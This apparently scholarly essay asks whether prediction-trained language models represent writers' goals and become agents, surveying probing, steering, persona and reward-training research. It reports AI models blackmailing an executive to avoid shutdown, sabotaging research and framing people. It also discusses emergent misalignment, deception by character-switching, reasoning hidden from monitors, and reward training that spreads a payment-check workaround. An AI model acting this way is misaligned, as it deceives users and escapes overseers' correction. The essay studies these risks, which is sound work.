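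That is probably close to the best possible result. Suppose each token is one statement, and the two sets of beliefs are equally large and don't overlap. Then a type O author's first five statements all come from the same set one time in 16, which makes the author look just like type A or type B. Type O authors wrote a third of the articles, so even an ideal reader would be wrong about 2% of the time. When Andreas started the network in its average state for type A articles, it wrote type A statements 89% of the time.

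However, these authors differ only in their beliefs, which they list at random, so the network had no goals to discover. Andreas relies on other people's experiments for evidence about goals. In 2017 Alec Radford and colleagues trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews and found a single neuron that predicted with 92% accuracy whether a review was positive or negative. Fixing the neuron at a high or low value made the network write positive or negative reviews. Andreas counts this as representing an intention to express an attitude. It is an intention only in a limited sense, because a delighted customer and a paid reviewer both express a positive attitude, but for different reasons.

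His example for desires is a set of questions that people on the internet often answer wrongly. A model answered about 38% of them truthfully with an ordinary prompt, 58% when the prompt attributed the answers to a Professor Smith who had thought carefully, and less than 20% when the prompt contained conspiracy theories. But replacing a conspiracy theorist with Professor Smith changes the speaker's knowledge and beliefs as well as the desire to tell the truth, so the experiment can't show which of these the model responded to.

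### Wanting praise or wanting criticism

Kwon (2026), in *They Infer What You Meant*, tested intent much more directly. In Kwon's messages, someone shares something they have made and wants either recognition or criticism. The two versions of a message differ only in the opening, where the sender says, for example, that they are proud of the object or that they would like to hear its flaws. Both end in the same words, such as "Okay, here it is: the birdhouse. It works now." Kwon wrote eight versions of each opening and used 60 objects. A linear probe read the model's activations at the end of the message, just before the reply, and Kwon always tested it on openings it hadn't been trained on.

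In Qwen2.5-3B, an open model with 3 billion parameters, the probe was right 74% of the time at layer 6 and 100% of the time at layer 24. A classifier that only counted words was right 48% of the time, no better than guessing. The probe also reached 100% in five other models with up to 14 billion parameters, and 99% in one with 32 billion. Kwon also got 99% on the base versions of two models, which means the models learned to represent the difference through prediction rather than through later training as assistants.

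These senders more or less say what they want. In a harder version they don't, and the model has to infer it from the situation. For example, one sender mentions that the object is a birthday present for their mother, while another is putting it in a portfolio. The probe was still right 87–95% of the time, depending on the model, but counting words was now right 65% of the time, partly because the messages about presents were warmer. Kwon therefore wrote warm messages from senders who wanted criticism, and neutral ones from senders who wanted recognition. A probe trained only on warm messages classified 83% of neutral ones correctly in Qwen2.5-3B, but only 63% in Llama-3.1-8B (guessing would give 50%). So the models represent something besides warmth, though in Llama little of it carries over from one kind of message to the other.

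Counting words is also a weak baseline. A word counter can't detect that "be blunt" and "don't spare my feelings" mean nearly the same thing, but any decent text model can. Beating the baseline shows that the probe doesn't depend on particular words, but not that it detects a goal rather than a general tone. Kwon did rule out one simple alternative, that the probe only detects whether the sender makes a request. When both kinds of sender made an explicit request, the probe was still right at least 90% of the time.

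The models' replies often did not reflect the goals that the models represented. By default, only 65% of Qwen2.5-3B's replies respected the wish for recognition, and the rest offered unrequested feedback. Telling the model to consider what the person was looking for lowered the figure to 45%. Kwon then took a direction derived from a probe and added it to the activations at a later layer, which raised the figure to 98%. None of 48 random directions of the same size had as strong an effect. Two of the other five models improved similarly, and the remaining three already respected the wish at least 82% of the time.

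The edit also reduced feedback to senders who had asked for it. In two Qwen models the share of replies with feedback fell from 77% to 7% and from 80% to 12%, and in Llama it fell from 68% to 42%. We would expect this whether the edit changed what the model took the sender to want or simply suppressed criticism. Kwon favours the first explanation, because the direction is almost perpendicular to the one that separates replies with feedback from replies without it. But two quite different directions at one layer of a network can have the same effect on the output. A test like the one with the manager would be more informative. It could use a sender who wants recognition but takes unmixed praise as a sign that nobody looked closely. If the first explanation is right, the same edit should make the model include a criticism or two.

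Kwon also tested whether a probe could distinguish people who want support with a difficulty from people who want it solved. The probe was right 71–86% of the time, compared with 57% for counting words. But editing the activations along the probe's direction changed the replies no more than editing them along random directions did.

Kwon wrote the templates and also the 23 free-form messages on which the probe made no mistakes, so we don't know how well it would work on other people's writing. Representing these goals is also especially useful for prediction, because whether a sender wants praise or criticism directly affects what a good conversational partner would write next. In contrast, the manager's wish to get rid of Sam may affect only a few words in her letter.

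Kunievsky and Evans (2025), in *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs*, propose a test that doesn't require access to activations. In their view, a model that understands intent should give the same distribution of answers to differently worded requests with the same intent, and different distributions when the intent differs. They divide the variation in a model's answers into a share due to intent, a share due to wording, and a remainder. They had GPT-4.1 generate 24 kinds of estimation question, on subjects such as travel and personal finance, and reworded the questions by translating them through several languages and back.

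Kunievsky and Evans found that intent accounted for about 20% of the variation in responses from two small Llama models and about 50% in three larger Llama and Gemma models. The larger models also reacted more to wording. But much of what they call intent is the content of the question. For example, they count changing the income in a tax question as a change of intent, although the person may want the same thing in both cases. Their measure shows whether a model responds to what someone is asking, which is easier than inferring why they are asking it.

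### Skill, age and other traits

Some traits of writers, such as chess skill, are easier to study than goals because researchers can check them against records. In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) trained two networks to predict the next character in transcripts of 16 million online chess games. The transcripts didn't include the players' ratings. A linear probe on the larger network classified players as rated below 1550 or above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy. The same kind of probe on an untrained network reached 69.3%.

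Karvonen then took the network's average activations in 2,000 games between strong players and subtracted its average activations in 2,000 games between weak players. Adding this difference to the activations while the network played raised its score against the weakest setting of the chess program Stockfish from 69.6% to 72.3%, and subtracting it lowered the score to 11.9%. Adding the difference helped much more in games that began with 20 random moves, where it raised the score from 16.7% to 43.2%.

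The probe classified 99.4% of the games with random openings as the work of weak players, so the network was probably continuing them with the bad moves that such players would make. The network had learned a good rule for inferring skill from human games, but the rule wrongly attributed random moves to weak players.

The edit changes play as a change in skill would, so Karvonen's result passes that check better than most. But the result concerns skill, which is not a goal. Nearly everyone in the data was trying to win, and a model can predict moves without separately representing a cause that never varies. To look for goals, researchers could add games in which some strong players lose on purpose, perhaps to encourage a child. Skill and goal would then affect play differently, because greater skill would help these players lose more convincingly.

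A network can predict a weak player's mistake and still represent what the player missed. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) studied Maia-2, a network that predicts what a human with a given rating would play in a given chess position. They chose over a million positions in which Maia-2 predicts a blunder at the lowest rating and the best move at high ratings. They then probed it for 172 chess concepts, such as a threat to a particular piece. The probes were right about 96% of the time, and changing the rating hardly affected their accuracy.

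Jiao and colleagues also retrained only Maia-2's last layer, which converts the activations into a move, to choose the best move. At the lowest ratings, the share of best moves rose from 14.4% to 82.8%. Some of that gain must come from the retraining itself, but the last layer couldn't have chosen so well if the activations had lacked the information about the position. Maia-2's activations therefore represent the threat even though the model predicts that the player won't respond to it, which fits Yudkowsky's distinction between predicting mistakes and being prone to them. So finding a fact in a network's activations doesn't tell us whether the network represents the person whose words or moves it is predicting as knowing that fact.

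For text models, the best-known evidence on traits concerns the people who talk to chatbots. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, had GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 write 13,900 conversations in which the user had an assigned age, gender, level of education or social class. They fitted linear probes to the activations of a Llama 2 chat model as it read the conversations. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, later checked how well a classifier could do with only the words and letter sequences in the same conversations:

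| Trait of the user | Probe on activations | Classifier on wording |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Gender | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| Education | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Social class | 0.97 | 0.96 |

The probes' accuracy is therefore almost no evidence about whether the model represents its users. The conversations were written to reveal these traits, and a simple classifier can detect them from the text. Garg recommends using such a baseline and measuring how much of the gap between its score and the best possible score a probe closes. Some other claims hold up well by this measure. For the Othello network, a baseline that ignores the flipping of discs scores 0.81, and a linear probe that labels discs as the current player's or the opponent's closes 92% of the gap between that and a perfect score.

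Garg also found that the wording classifier's accuracy fell to 0.76–0.90 when it was trained on conversations written by GPT-3.5 and tested on ones written by Llama 2. The classifier had partly learned how GPT-3.5 portrays old or wealthy people. A probe on activations that stayed accurate after the same switch would be better evidence that a model represents the trait itself.

Chen and colleagues' edits are stronger evidence. For each trait, they chose 30 questions whose answers might depend on it, and pushed the model's activations towards one value of the trait or its opposite. GPT-4 correctly matched the answers to the values 93–100% of the time, depending on the trait. In one case, the unedited chatbot offered both direct and connecting flights to Hawaii, but after an edit towards lower social class it said there were no direct flights. The model evidently adjusts its answers to something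 like the user's class, although later training as an assistant may have taught it to do so.

### What other people believe

Theory of mind is psychologists' term for the ability to keep track of what others believe and want. The standard test uses a false belief. In *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) gave two chat models a set of stories. In one of the stories, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version but not in the other. The models have to say what Noor thinks is in the pitcher.

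Zhu and colleagues fitted linear probes to each attention head of Mistral-7B. Many heads carried information about what was really in the pitcher. Most were at chance for what Noor believed, but a group in the middle layers exceeded 80%. The researchers then pushed the activations in a direction that marks a statement as true for the character and false in reality. These are the shares of stories that the models answered correctly, with the last column counting only stories where they got both versions right:

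| | Character sees the change | Character doesn't see it | Both versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.95 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Mistral-7B, edited | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 0.73 | 0.47 | 0.37 |
| DeepSeek-7B, edited | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.38 |

Random edits made almost no difference to Mistral, so its improvement is good evidence that the direction is related to beliefs. The evidence from DeepSeek is weaker, because after the edit it got far more of the false-belief stories right but hardly any more pairs. The edit may have made it more likely to say that characters are mistaken without helping it tell when they are. The direction also improved Mistral's false-belief answers on two other tasks, though by less. Its score rose from 0.30 to 0.40 for predicting what a character will do, and from 0.22 to 0.38 for inferring a belief from an action.

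Noor is a character, and the story says whether she saw the swap. Authors seldom state such things about themselves. A network that can represent Noor's belief has some of what it would need to represent the manager's, but the experiment doesn't show that it represents the beliefs of whoever is writing. *Agentic Large Language Models* adds that a model's representation of what is true in a story is fairly stable, while its representation of another person's belief can shift when the prompt changes in ways that shouldn't matter.

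Behavioural tests have had similarly mixed results. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes how Michal Kosinski had an assistant write 40 new false-belief tasks, so that models couldn't have memorised them, and found that GPT-4 solved about as many as six-year-old children do. Tomer Ullman made small changes to such tasks. In a classic version, someone finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and wrongly assumes that it contains chocolate. Ullman made the bag transparent, so the person could see the popcorn, but GPT-3.5 often answered as if the person still held the false belief.

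GPT-3.5 is now several generations old. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) reports that reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, score almost perfectly on the Strange Stories test. This test is more relevant to goals than the false-belief test, because the model must explain why a character says something they don't mean, such as a white lie. Some models did slightly worse on sarcasm and on double bluffs, where someone tells the truth expecting not to be believed. *Agentic Large Language Models*, from October 2026, still describes frontier models' performance as brittle when researchers make simple changes to the tests. It also notes that a model may correctly identify what someone thinks and then fail to act accordingly, as Kwon's models did with the wish for recognition.

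### When the words suggest one goal and the circumstances another

The spliced proteins were a good test because almost the whole sequence pointed to the usual shape, while the missing part made that shape implausible. An equivalent test for text needs wording that points to one goal and circumstances that imply another. The manager's letter could be used for such a test. The model would first read earlier emails that never mention her motives but show either that her team can't meet its deadlines without Sam or that she has repeatedly asked to have him transferred. It would then read a warm or cool version of the letter, followed by a message from the other company that it can't hire anyone until next year. Finally, it would predict whether the manager's next private message expresses relief or disappointment.

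| Letter | Circumstances | Prediction from the wording | Prediction from the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm | She relies on Sam | Relief | Relief |
| Warm | She wants Sam to leave | Relief | Disappointment |
| Cool | She relies on Sam | Disappointment | Relief |
| Cool | She wants Sam to leave | Disappointment | Disappointment |

Only the two middle rows distinguish the explanations, and most text in the training data probably resembles the other two. A model could still get the middle rows right by recognising a familiar story, since people have often written about glowing references for unwanted employees. Researchers would therefore also need stranger motives, and letters by many writers whose goals were assigned at random. They could also fit a probe for the goal on other kinds of text and test it on the letters. Finally, they could edit the model's representation of the goal in two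 versions, one where the company trusts praise and one where it doesn't, and check whether the effect on the letter reverses.

Jones, Trott and Bergen (2024), in *Comparing Humans and Large Language Models on an Experimental Protocol Inventory*, ran an experiment similar to the first part of this. In one of their 16 pairs of passages, someone says that it's cold in a room where the heater is broken. If the speaker doesn't know it's broken, the remark is probably a request to turn it on. If the speaker does know, it is more likely to be a complaint. The words are the same in both cases, so a reader has to infer the goal from what the speaker knows.

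People were less likely to see a request when the speaker knew about the obstacle, though they gave the expected answer only about 62% of the time. GPT-3 interpreted every remark as a request, so it scored 50%, and what the speaker knew had no significant effect on its probabilities. Like the structure predictors with the spliced proteins, it kept to the usual interpretation after a change that should have overturned it. Four base models from the same family also scored around 50%, and the larger ones were not consistently better. Recent models' scores on Strange Stories suggest that they would do much better than these old models.

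Jones and colleagues measured only the models' answers. Kwon's warm messages from people who wanted criticism come closer to testing the internal representation, because their tone suggests one wish and the situation another. The probe separated the two wishes perfectly among warm messages, but its mixed results when moved from warm to neutral messages leave some doubt about how general that representation is. None of the experiments described here checks whether an edited goal has opposite effects under opposite beliefs. Such a check should include base models, because training a chat model as an assistant also encourages it to work out what people want.

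## Does modelling goal-directed authors make a model act like an agent?

A text model could represent the manager's wish to get rid of Sam without acting to fulfil it. People who say such a model "has goals" may mean several different things, which the example of a travel assistant can illustrate.

Suppose Ana has to be in Lyon by noon on Friday, and a text model is given her emails. If its activations encode the deadline, and it uses this to predict that a train arriving at 12:30 would annoy her, it represents her goal. If it drafts the message she would send to a travel agent, asking for the 8:10 train, it writes as someone with her goal would. A novelist can do both for a murderer without sharing the murderer's goal.

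Once the model is connected to a booking site, it finds that the 8:10 is sold out. It looks for another train, rejects the 7:40 because a three-minute connection is too risky, and books the 7:15. This behaviour is agent-like because the model chooses each step for its expected effect on Ana's arrival and adjusts when circumstances change. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), a post from Anthropic, similarly defines agency as having preferences about future states, reasoning about the consequences of actions, and acting to bring about the preferred states.

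A system with the goal of predicting well would be different again, because it would choose actions to make its own predictions more accurate. It might steer Ana towards a routine trip with standard confirmation emails, because those are easy to predict, whether or not the trip got her to Lyon.

A model can represent a goal without writing or acting accordingly. Kwon's models represented a sender's wish for recognition but often criticised the sender's work. The theorems about agents show that a capable enough agent must have a world model, but they don't show that anything with a world model is an agent.

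### When a string of letters becomes an act

With proteins, it is easy to tell a description from the thing it describes. Madani and colleagues (2023) trained ProGen further on five families of lysozymes, enzymes that break down the cell walls of bacteria, and then used it to generate new ones. Some worked about as well as natural lysozymes, and the new sequences had as little as 31.4% in common with any natural protein. ESM3 generated a protein that glows green and matches the nearest known fluorescent protein at only 58% of positions. The networks themselves do not break down bacteria or glow. They produced strings of letters, and laboratories had to make the DNA and get cells to build the proteins.

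By the same reasoning, a text model that writes a convincing letter from a ruthless manager is not a ruthless manager. But the comparison with protein models fails once software carries out what the text model writes. A travel agent might type "Book one seat on the 7:15." If a model writes the same sentence and its output goes straight to a booking site, the site issues the ticket, without the laboratory step needed to turn a predicted sequence into a protein.

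Engineers usually also run the model in a loop, where software adds the site's reply to the text and the model continues from there. If the reply is "sold out", a good prediction of what a competent travel agent would type next is a search for another train. A network that only predicts the next token can therefore be part of a system that adapts its actions to results. The better the predictions, the closer the system comes to pursuing Ana's goal as well as the imagined travel agent would.

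The work on ESM3's glowing protein used a kind of feedback loop. An early design glowed only faintly, and the researchers gave it back to the network as the starting point for a brighter one. The process as a whole adapted to results, but people measured the glow and decided what counted as better. A text model in a loop can also judge the results, because people write down their judgements as well as their actions.

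### The simulator and its characters

*Simulators* (2022), by the pseudonymous writer janus, gave this debate much of its vocabulary. Janus compared GPT to the laws of physics, which have no aims, although some things that obey them, such as people, do. GPT provides a rule for how a text continues, and when software applies that rule repeatedly, characters with their own aims appear in the text. Janus called GPT a simulator and the characters simulacra. One simulator can produce both a swindler and the victim in the same dialogue, so it makes little sense to ask which of them has GPT's goals. On this account, training a model to predict does not restrict what its characters want.

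The simulation janus described happens when software samples text from GPT step by step, and its state is the text so far. This description leaves open how the network makes each prediction, although readers sometimes took janus to mean that GPT does it by running a model of the world forward in time.

Yudkowsky holds that a predictor need not resemble what it predicts, so a model that predicts goal-directed authors need not be like them. ESM-2 is a good example, since it predicts which parts of a protein chain will touch by recognising motifs, and nothing inside it folds. He and janus agree that one can't infer a network's own nature from the characters it produces. But janus's comparison with physics suggests that the network has no aims apart from those of its characters, whereas Yudkowsky thinks that the abilities needed to predict everybody could belong to something quite unlike a person.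 Neither the protein results nor fluent dialogue can settle this disagreement, because both show only what a network can represent or produce.

### Does prediction reward steering the text?

If a network had a goal of its own after prediction training, the most obvious one would be to predict well. A network that writes text could pursue that goal by making the text more predictable. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* examines whether training rewards this behaviour, and distinguishes it from two kinds of foresight that training does reward.

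Training rewards thinking about the future when that helps with the present prediction. A network that predicts a strong chess player's next move does better if it works out the opponent's reply. Training also rewards preparing for later predictions. A network that has just read "The Eiffel Tower" begins to retrieve the tower's location, although the next word is probably "is" and the location matters only later. The post describes informal experiments with transformers of 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters, in which the researchers stopped training from adjusting earlier computations to improve later predictions. This did little harm to the smallest networks and more to larger ones. The post gives no figures, and its author calls the experiments preliminary.

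Training does not reward a network for changing what comes later, because the documents already exist and its predictions cannot alter them. Suppose that half the documents with a certain opening continue with the word A and half with B. After A the ending is always the same. After B there are 1,024 equally likely endings, so the loss on the ending is 10 bits. A network that gives A and B a probability of 0.5 each has an average loss of 1 bit on the word and 5 bits on the ending. If it gives A a probability of 0.9 instead, its average loss on the word rises to 1.74 bits, while its loss on the ending stays at 5 bits because half the documents still continue with B.

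If developers instead scored the network on predicting text it had written itself, it could reduce its loss to zero by always writing A. Ordinary prediction training gives no such incentive, a property that *How LLMs are and are not myopic* calls consequence-blindness.

Consequence-blindness is a property of the training, and a trained network could still have a goal that the training doesn't reward. The argument also weakens when companies train on text that earlier models wrote, because the data then depend partly on how such models behave. The post's author considers the effect unclear. A consequence-blind model's output can also be harmful. A model that predicts a power-hungry character will write what that character would do, and if the model has tools, it can carry out the character's plans.

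In reward training, by contrast, the model writes its own text, often uses tools, and receives a score that depends on what happened. If the endings that follow A score higher than the others, training makes A more common. An assistant that books trains may have learned from millions of such scores, so we can't assume that it is as indifferent to later events as its base model.

### The Assistant as a character

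Anthropic's persona selection account extends the simulator idea to post-training. Marks and colleagues propose that a base model learns to simulate many characters, and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, whom users then talk to. They say the idea is not original to them and credit Andreas and janus, among others.

On this account, further training on an example should make the Assistant more like the sort of character who would give that response to that request. Marks and colleagues describe an experiment in which the training data contained no examples of the behaviour. Berglund and colleagues (2023) trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin answers in German. When they then told the model to respond as Pangolin, it answered in German.

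Emergent misalignment is a more worrying case. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o, a post-trained model, on about 6,000 examples in which an assistant writes code with security holes and doesn't tell the user. They then asked it questions unrelated to code. On a selected set of questions, around 20% of its answers were misaligned, for instance expressing a wish to harm or rule over people. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers.

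Invented numbers can illustrate how the persona account explains this. Suppose the model initially treats the Assistant as an honest programmer with probability 0.98 and as a malicious one with probability 0.02. An honest programmer leaves a hidden security hole in 1 program in 100, and a malicious one does so in half. By Bayes' rule, one insecure program raises the probability of malice to 0.51, and a second raises it to 0.98. A malicious programmer also has other unpleasant traits, so the model shows those along with the bad code. But if the user has asked for insecure code, perhaps for a class on security, both kinds of programmer would write it, so the probability doesn't change.

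Betley and colleagues tried that variation too, and the broad misalignment largely disappeared. The programs were the same, so the difference is hard to explain if bad code directly damages the model. Developers now use this technique deliberately and call it inoculation prompting. But updating the probabilities of characters can't fully explain the results. Thousands of insecure programs should make an ideal reasoner practically certain that the Assistant is malicious, yet most of the retrained model's answers were unremarkable. Marks and colleagues themselves consider it somewhat too strong to say that further training only updates the probabilities of characters already in the model.

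Wang and colleagues (2025) looked for the cause inside GPT-4o using sparse autoencoders, and found features that became more active in the misaligned versions. The one that controlled the effect most strongly was a feature they named "toxic persona". Turning it up or down increased or suppressed misaligned answers. It was also active on quotations from morally questionable characters in the kind of documents used in prediction training. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap compare individual neurons before and after further training in models with this and other implanted faults. They likewise conclude that the training reuses what neurons already did.

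So training on insecure code appears to bring out a character that the network had learned to represent through prediction. The intervention provides better evidence for this than a probe alone would. But most of the evidence consists of answers to questions, and writing a villain's answer, such as a wish to rule the world, is very different from pursuing power through a series of actions and adjusting them when they fail.

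### Blackmail by an assistant with an email account

Anthropic tested models in situations closer to real agency. In one scenario, the model works for a fictional company and has access to its email. The emails show that an executive called Kyle is about to shut the model down and is having an affair. Some models threatened to expose the affair unless Kyle called off the shutdown.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, investigated where this behaviour came from and how to remove it. They considered whether post-training had rewarded it by accident, whether it had spread from training for other abilities, or whether safety training had not covered such situations. They favour the last explanation. Almost all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of chats without tools, so when the model was given an email account and placed in a dramatic situation, it fell back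 on what it had learned from prediction about how an AI in such a story behaves. In a related test, where the model could sabotage cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often if the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

They then gave Claude Sonnet 4, which is a post-trained model, different kinds of further training. These are its average rates of misaligned behaviour in three scenarios, involving blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime:

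| Further training | Misaligned behaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Refusing to misbehave in similar scenarios (30 million tokens) | 15% |
| Refusing and explaining the ethical reasons (about 30 million tokens) | about 3% |
| Refusing and explaining the ethical reasons (about 85 million tokens) | about 1% |
| Advising users who face ethical dilemmas (3 million tokens) | about 1% |

The advice worked as well as the largest set of refusals with one twenty-eighth of the text, even though the user faces the dilemma in it and the model takes no action. It also improved behaviour more on a broader automated assessment. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. The researchers had Claude rewrite each response to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document that describes how Claude should behave and why. Without that step, the rate was 19%.

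In other experiments, researchers trained a base model on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well. They then lightly post-trained it on ordinary chats, because a pure base model doesn't reliably act as an assistant. The stories weren't about blackmail, yet with a large enough set of documents the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. The difference came from documents that the network had learned to predict, so this is the most direct evidence here that prediction training affects how a later agent acts.

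It doesn't prove that stories caused the original behaviour, just as aspirin relieving a headache doesn't prove that a lack of aspirin caused it. Kutasov and colleagues' explanation also leaves some doubt about what kind of goal was involved. A model may send a threatening email because it expects the threat to prevent the shutdown, or because a threat is what usually comes next in such a story. Changing the scenario so that Kyle can't stop the shutdown could distinguish the two. If the model was pursuing its own survival, it should leave Kyle alone and look for someone who can stop it.

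In *Interpretability team priorities update*, however, Lindsey (2026), who leads the work at Anthropic, writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. These observations also concern post-trained models. They fit the poor results from training on refusals alone, and suggest that the success of the advice was not typical. We would expect a person who had taken on a character to keep it from one task to the next, so narrow effects are also a problem for the persona account, unless the model treats different tasks as involving different characters.

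### What reward adds

Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of brain-like AI, thinks the main danger comes from reward. In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), he argued that today's language models get their competence largely from imitating people, whereas brains get theirs from reinforcement learning, which is learning from reward. *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (Byrnes, 2026) builds on this argument to make a prediction about artificial superintelligence (ASI).

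He argues that a system which founds companies or invents new sciences can't be choosing its actions at random, and he sees only two explanations that work in practice. The system may imitate people who know what to do, in which case it will tend to be about as considerate as they are. Or it may have desires about the future and search for actions that fulfil them, which he calls consequentialism. Such a search uses whatever means work. An aim like "it's good if the human is happy" can lead to drugging the human, and "it's bad to lie" turns into "it's bad to get caught lying". He notes that programmers who worked on reinforcement learning before language models became dominant were used to systems that exploited every loophole in their objectives.

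Byrnes does not expect imitation alone to lead to superintelligence, so he thinks developers will turn to consequentialism, either by modifying language models or by replacing them. He illustrates this with millions of AI systems sealed in a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years. To invent science and industry without outside help, as humanity did, the systems would need some way to decide which new ideas to keep, and Byrnes argues that this decision must depend on results. Over the centuries, whatever they had learned by imitating people would matter less and less.

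A commenter replied that people also keep ideas based on results, but social instincts stop most of them from being ruthless. If language models have picked up something like those instincts by imitation, they might learn from results in the same humane way. The commenter also pointed out that developers increasingly use reward training, so evidence that most abilities come from prediction may soon be out of date. Byrnes answered that models imitate what people know much better than how people learn. His claims about the limits of imitation are the most contestable part of his case, but his warning about reward doesn't depend on them, because it applies to any model that gets enough reward training.

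Reward can change a character that a model learned from prediction, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose an assistant has learned from predicting text to get around a payment check, as a crook in a novel might, and does so in 10% of its attempts to book a train. These attempts succeed 90% of the time and honest ones 60%. Suppose also that training rewards any successful booking, honest or not, and that each round makes each kind of attempt more common in proportion to its success rate. After one round, the share of dishonest attempts is 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.54), or 14%. After ten rounds it is 86%.

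If the assistant had never tried the trick, these rewards could not have made it more common. This is one reason to think that what a model learned from prediction still matters during reward training. But reward can also produce goal-directed behaviour without any earlier training. Marks and colleagues cite networks that began with random weights and learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level without any human games, so they had no authors or characters to draw on.

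### Base models and what becomes of them

The agents people use have gone through prediction training, training on examples of good responses, and usually a great deal of reward training. They also have instructions, tools and a loop that somebody designed. When an agent books a train after two failed attempts, its persistence could come from any of these. Only comparing versions of the same model can show what each contributes.

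Some comparisons find that post-training leaves much of the base model unchanged. Lu and colleagues (2025) found a direction in models' activations that represents how much the current character resembles a helpful assistant. The same direction exists in the base models, where it seems to represent helpful, professional people. Sparse autoencoders fitted to base models usually work well on the post-trained versions too. When Marks and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a poem about cats without the usual chat formatting, it continued the text as if the request were part of a programmer's notebook file, much as a base model might.

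Other comparisons find changes. Marks and colleagues wrote a message in which a user promises to flip a coin. If it lands heads, the model must solve a dice problem, which Claude Sonnet 4.5 tends to prefer, and if it lands tails, the model must help poison a city's water. The message breaks off just before the result. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued it with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 variants with different tasks, it consistently favoured the side linked to the task it preferred. Its base model typically gave each side about 50%.

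The base model behaved as we would expect from training that ignores the consequences of predictions, since coins in ordinary documents land either way. The post-trained model behaved as if its preferences affected the coin. Writing "heads" also determines which task comes next, so the model could have been steering the text towards the task it preferred. But the Assistant's preferences might also have influenced the user's part of the text, or the model might have learned to expect stories in which the Assistant gets what it wants. The experiment doesn't distinguish these explanations, but it does rule out the idea that a post-trained model still just predicts ordinary text.

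Marks and colleagues describe a range of views about what the network might contain besides the Assistant. At one extreme, the network is an alien creature that plays the Assistant for its own reasons, much like Doomimir's captured actress. At the other, it is like an operating system on which the Assistant runs, with no aims apart from the Assistant's. They say the second view fits most of what they have seen, but they are unsure how complete it is.

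They also describe an intermediate case. If developers rewarded an assistant for keeping users in conversation, the network might learn to switch characters whenever a user seemed bored. The switching would hold the user's attention even though none of the characters was trying to. The goal of holding attention would come from reward, but all the behaviour serving it would come from characters learned by prediction.

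### Inherited goals and rewarded ones

If an agent's goals come mainly from the people and characters in its training text, Marks and colleagues would expect its dangerous behaviour to arise from familiar traits such as ambition, paranoia or resentment. Researchers can look for these traits because the training text contains many examples of them. Developers could also prevent some dangerous behaviour by changing the training text. Tice and colleagues (2026) found that adding descriptions of badly behaved AIs to the data for prediction training made the resulting assistants behave worse, and that adding descriptions of well-behaved AIs made them behave better.

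However, inherited goals are not necessarily good. When someone started Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with an unfinished sentence about hiding its secret goal, the model completed it with "making paperclips", a standard example in writing about AI disasters. Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that anything in post-training would encourage that goal, so the model presumably learned from such writing to associate it with secretive AIs.

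Goals that come from reward need different precautions, starting with checking what the reward measures. An assistant rewarded for completing bookings may learn to complete them by any means, and a search for signs of malice could miss this. Marks and colleagues imagine a similar problem with deception, in which a network can simulate Alice, whose knowledge runs to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train the network to deny any knowledge of the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to simulate Alice lying, or to switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. Switching to Bob would still deceive the user, but a probe for lying might find nothing because Bob doesn't know about the 2024 Olympics.

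Monitoring models' written reasoning would help with either kind of goal, but Lindsey reports that this is becoming less reliable. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so more of what leads to an action may be visible only in its activations.

Agents probably get goals from both sources, so much depends on whether reward training strengthens or erodes the character the model already had. Kutasov and colleagues tested this with four versions of a small Claude model, three of which had first trained on documents about the constitution. All four were then rewarded for harmless behaviour, and the benefit of the documents lasted until the end of that training. This is encouraging, but the reward and the documents favoured the same conduct. The researchers do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning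 to cheat if its rewards encouraged cheating.

*I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* accepts the persona account for present models, but raises a further problem with relying on an inherited character. No training text contains a real superintelligent AI, so a model that reward training made superintelligent would have to extrapolate from the characters it knows, and the result might not be anything people would want.

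Researchers have begun to measure how reward training affects particular traits. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with collaborators at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a mathematical framework for the pressures that make a trait more or less common during this training. For the assistant that gets around payment checks, such measurements could show whether the habit was becoming more common because it led to more bookings. Developers could then change the reward before the habit became dominant.
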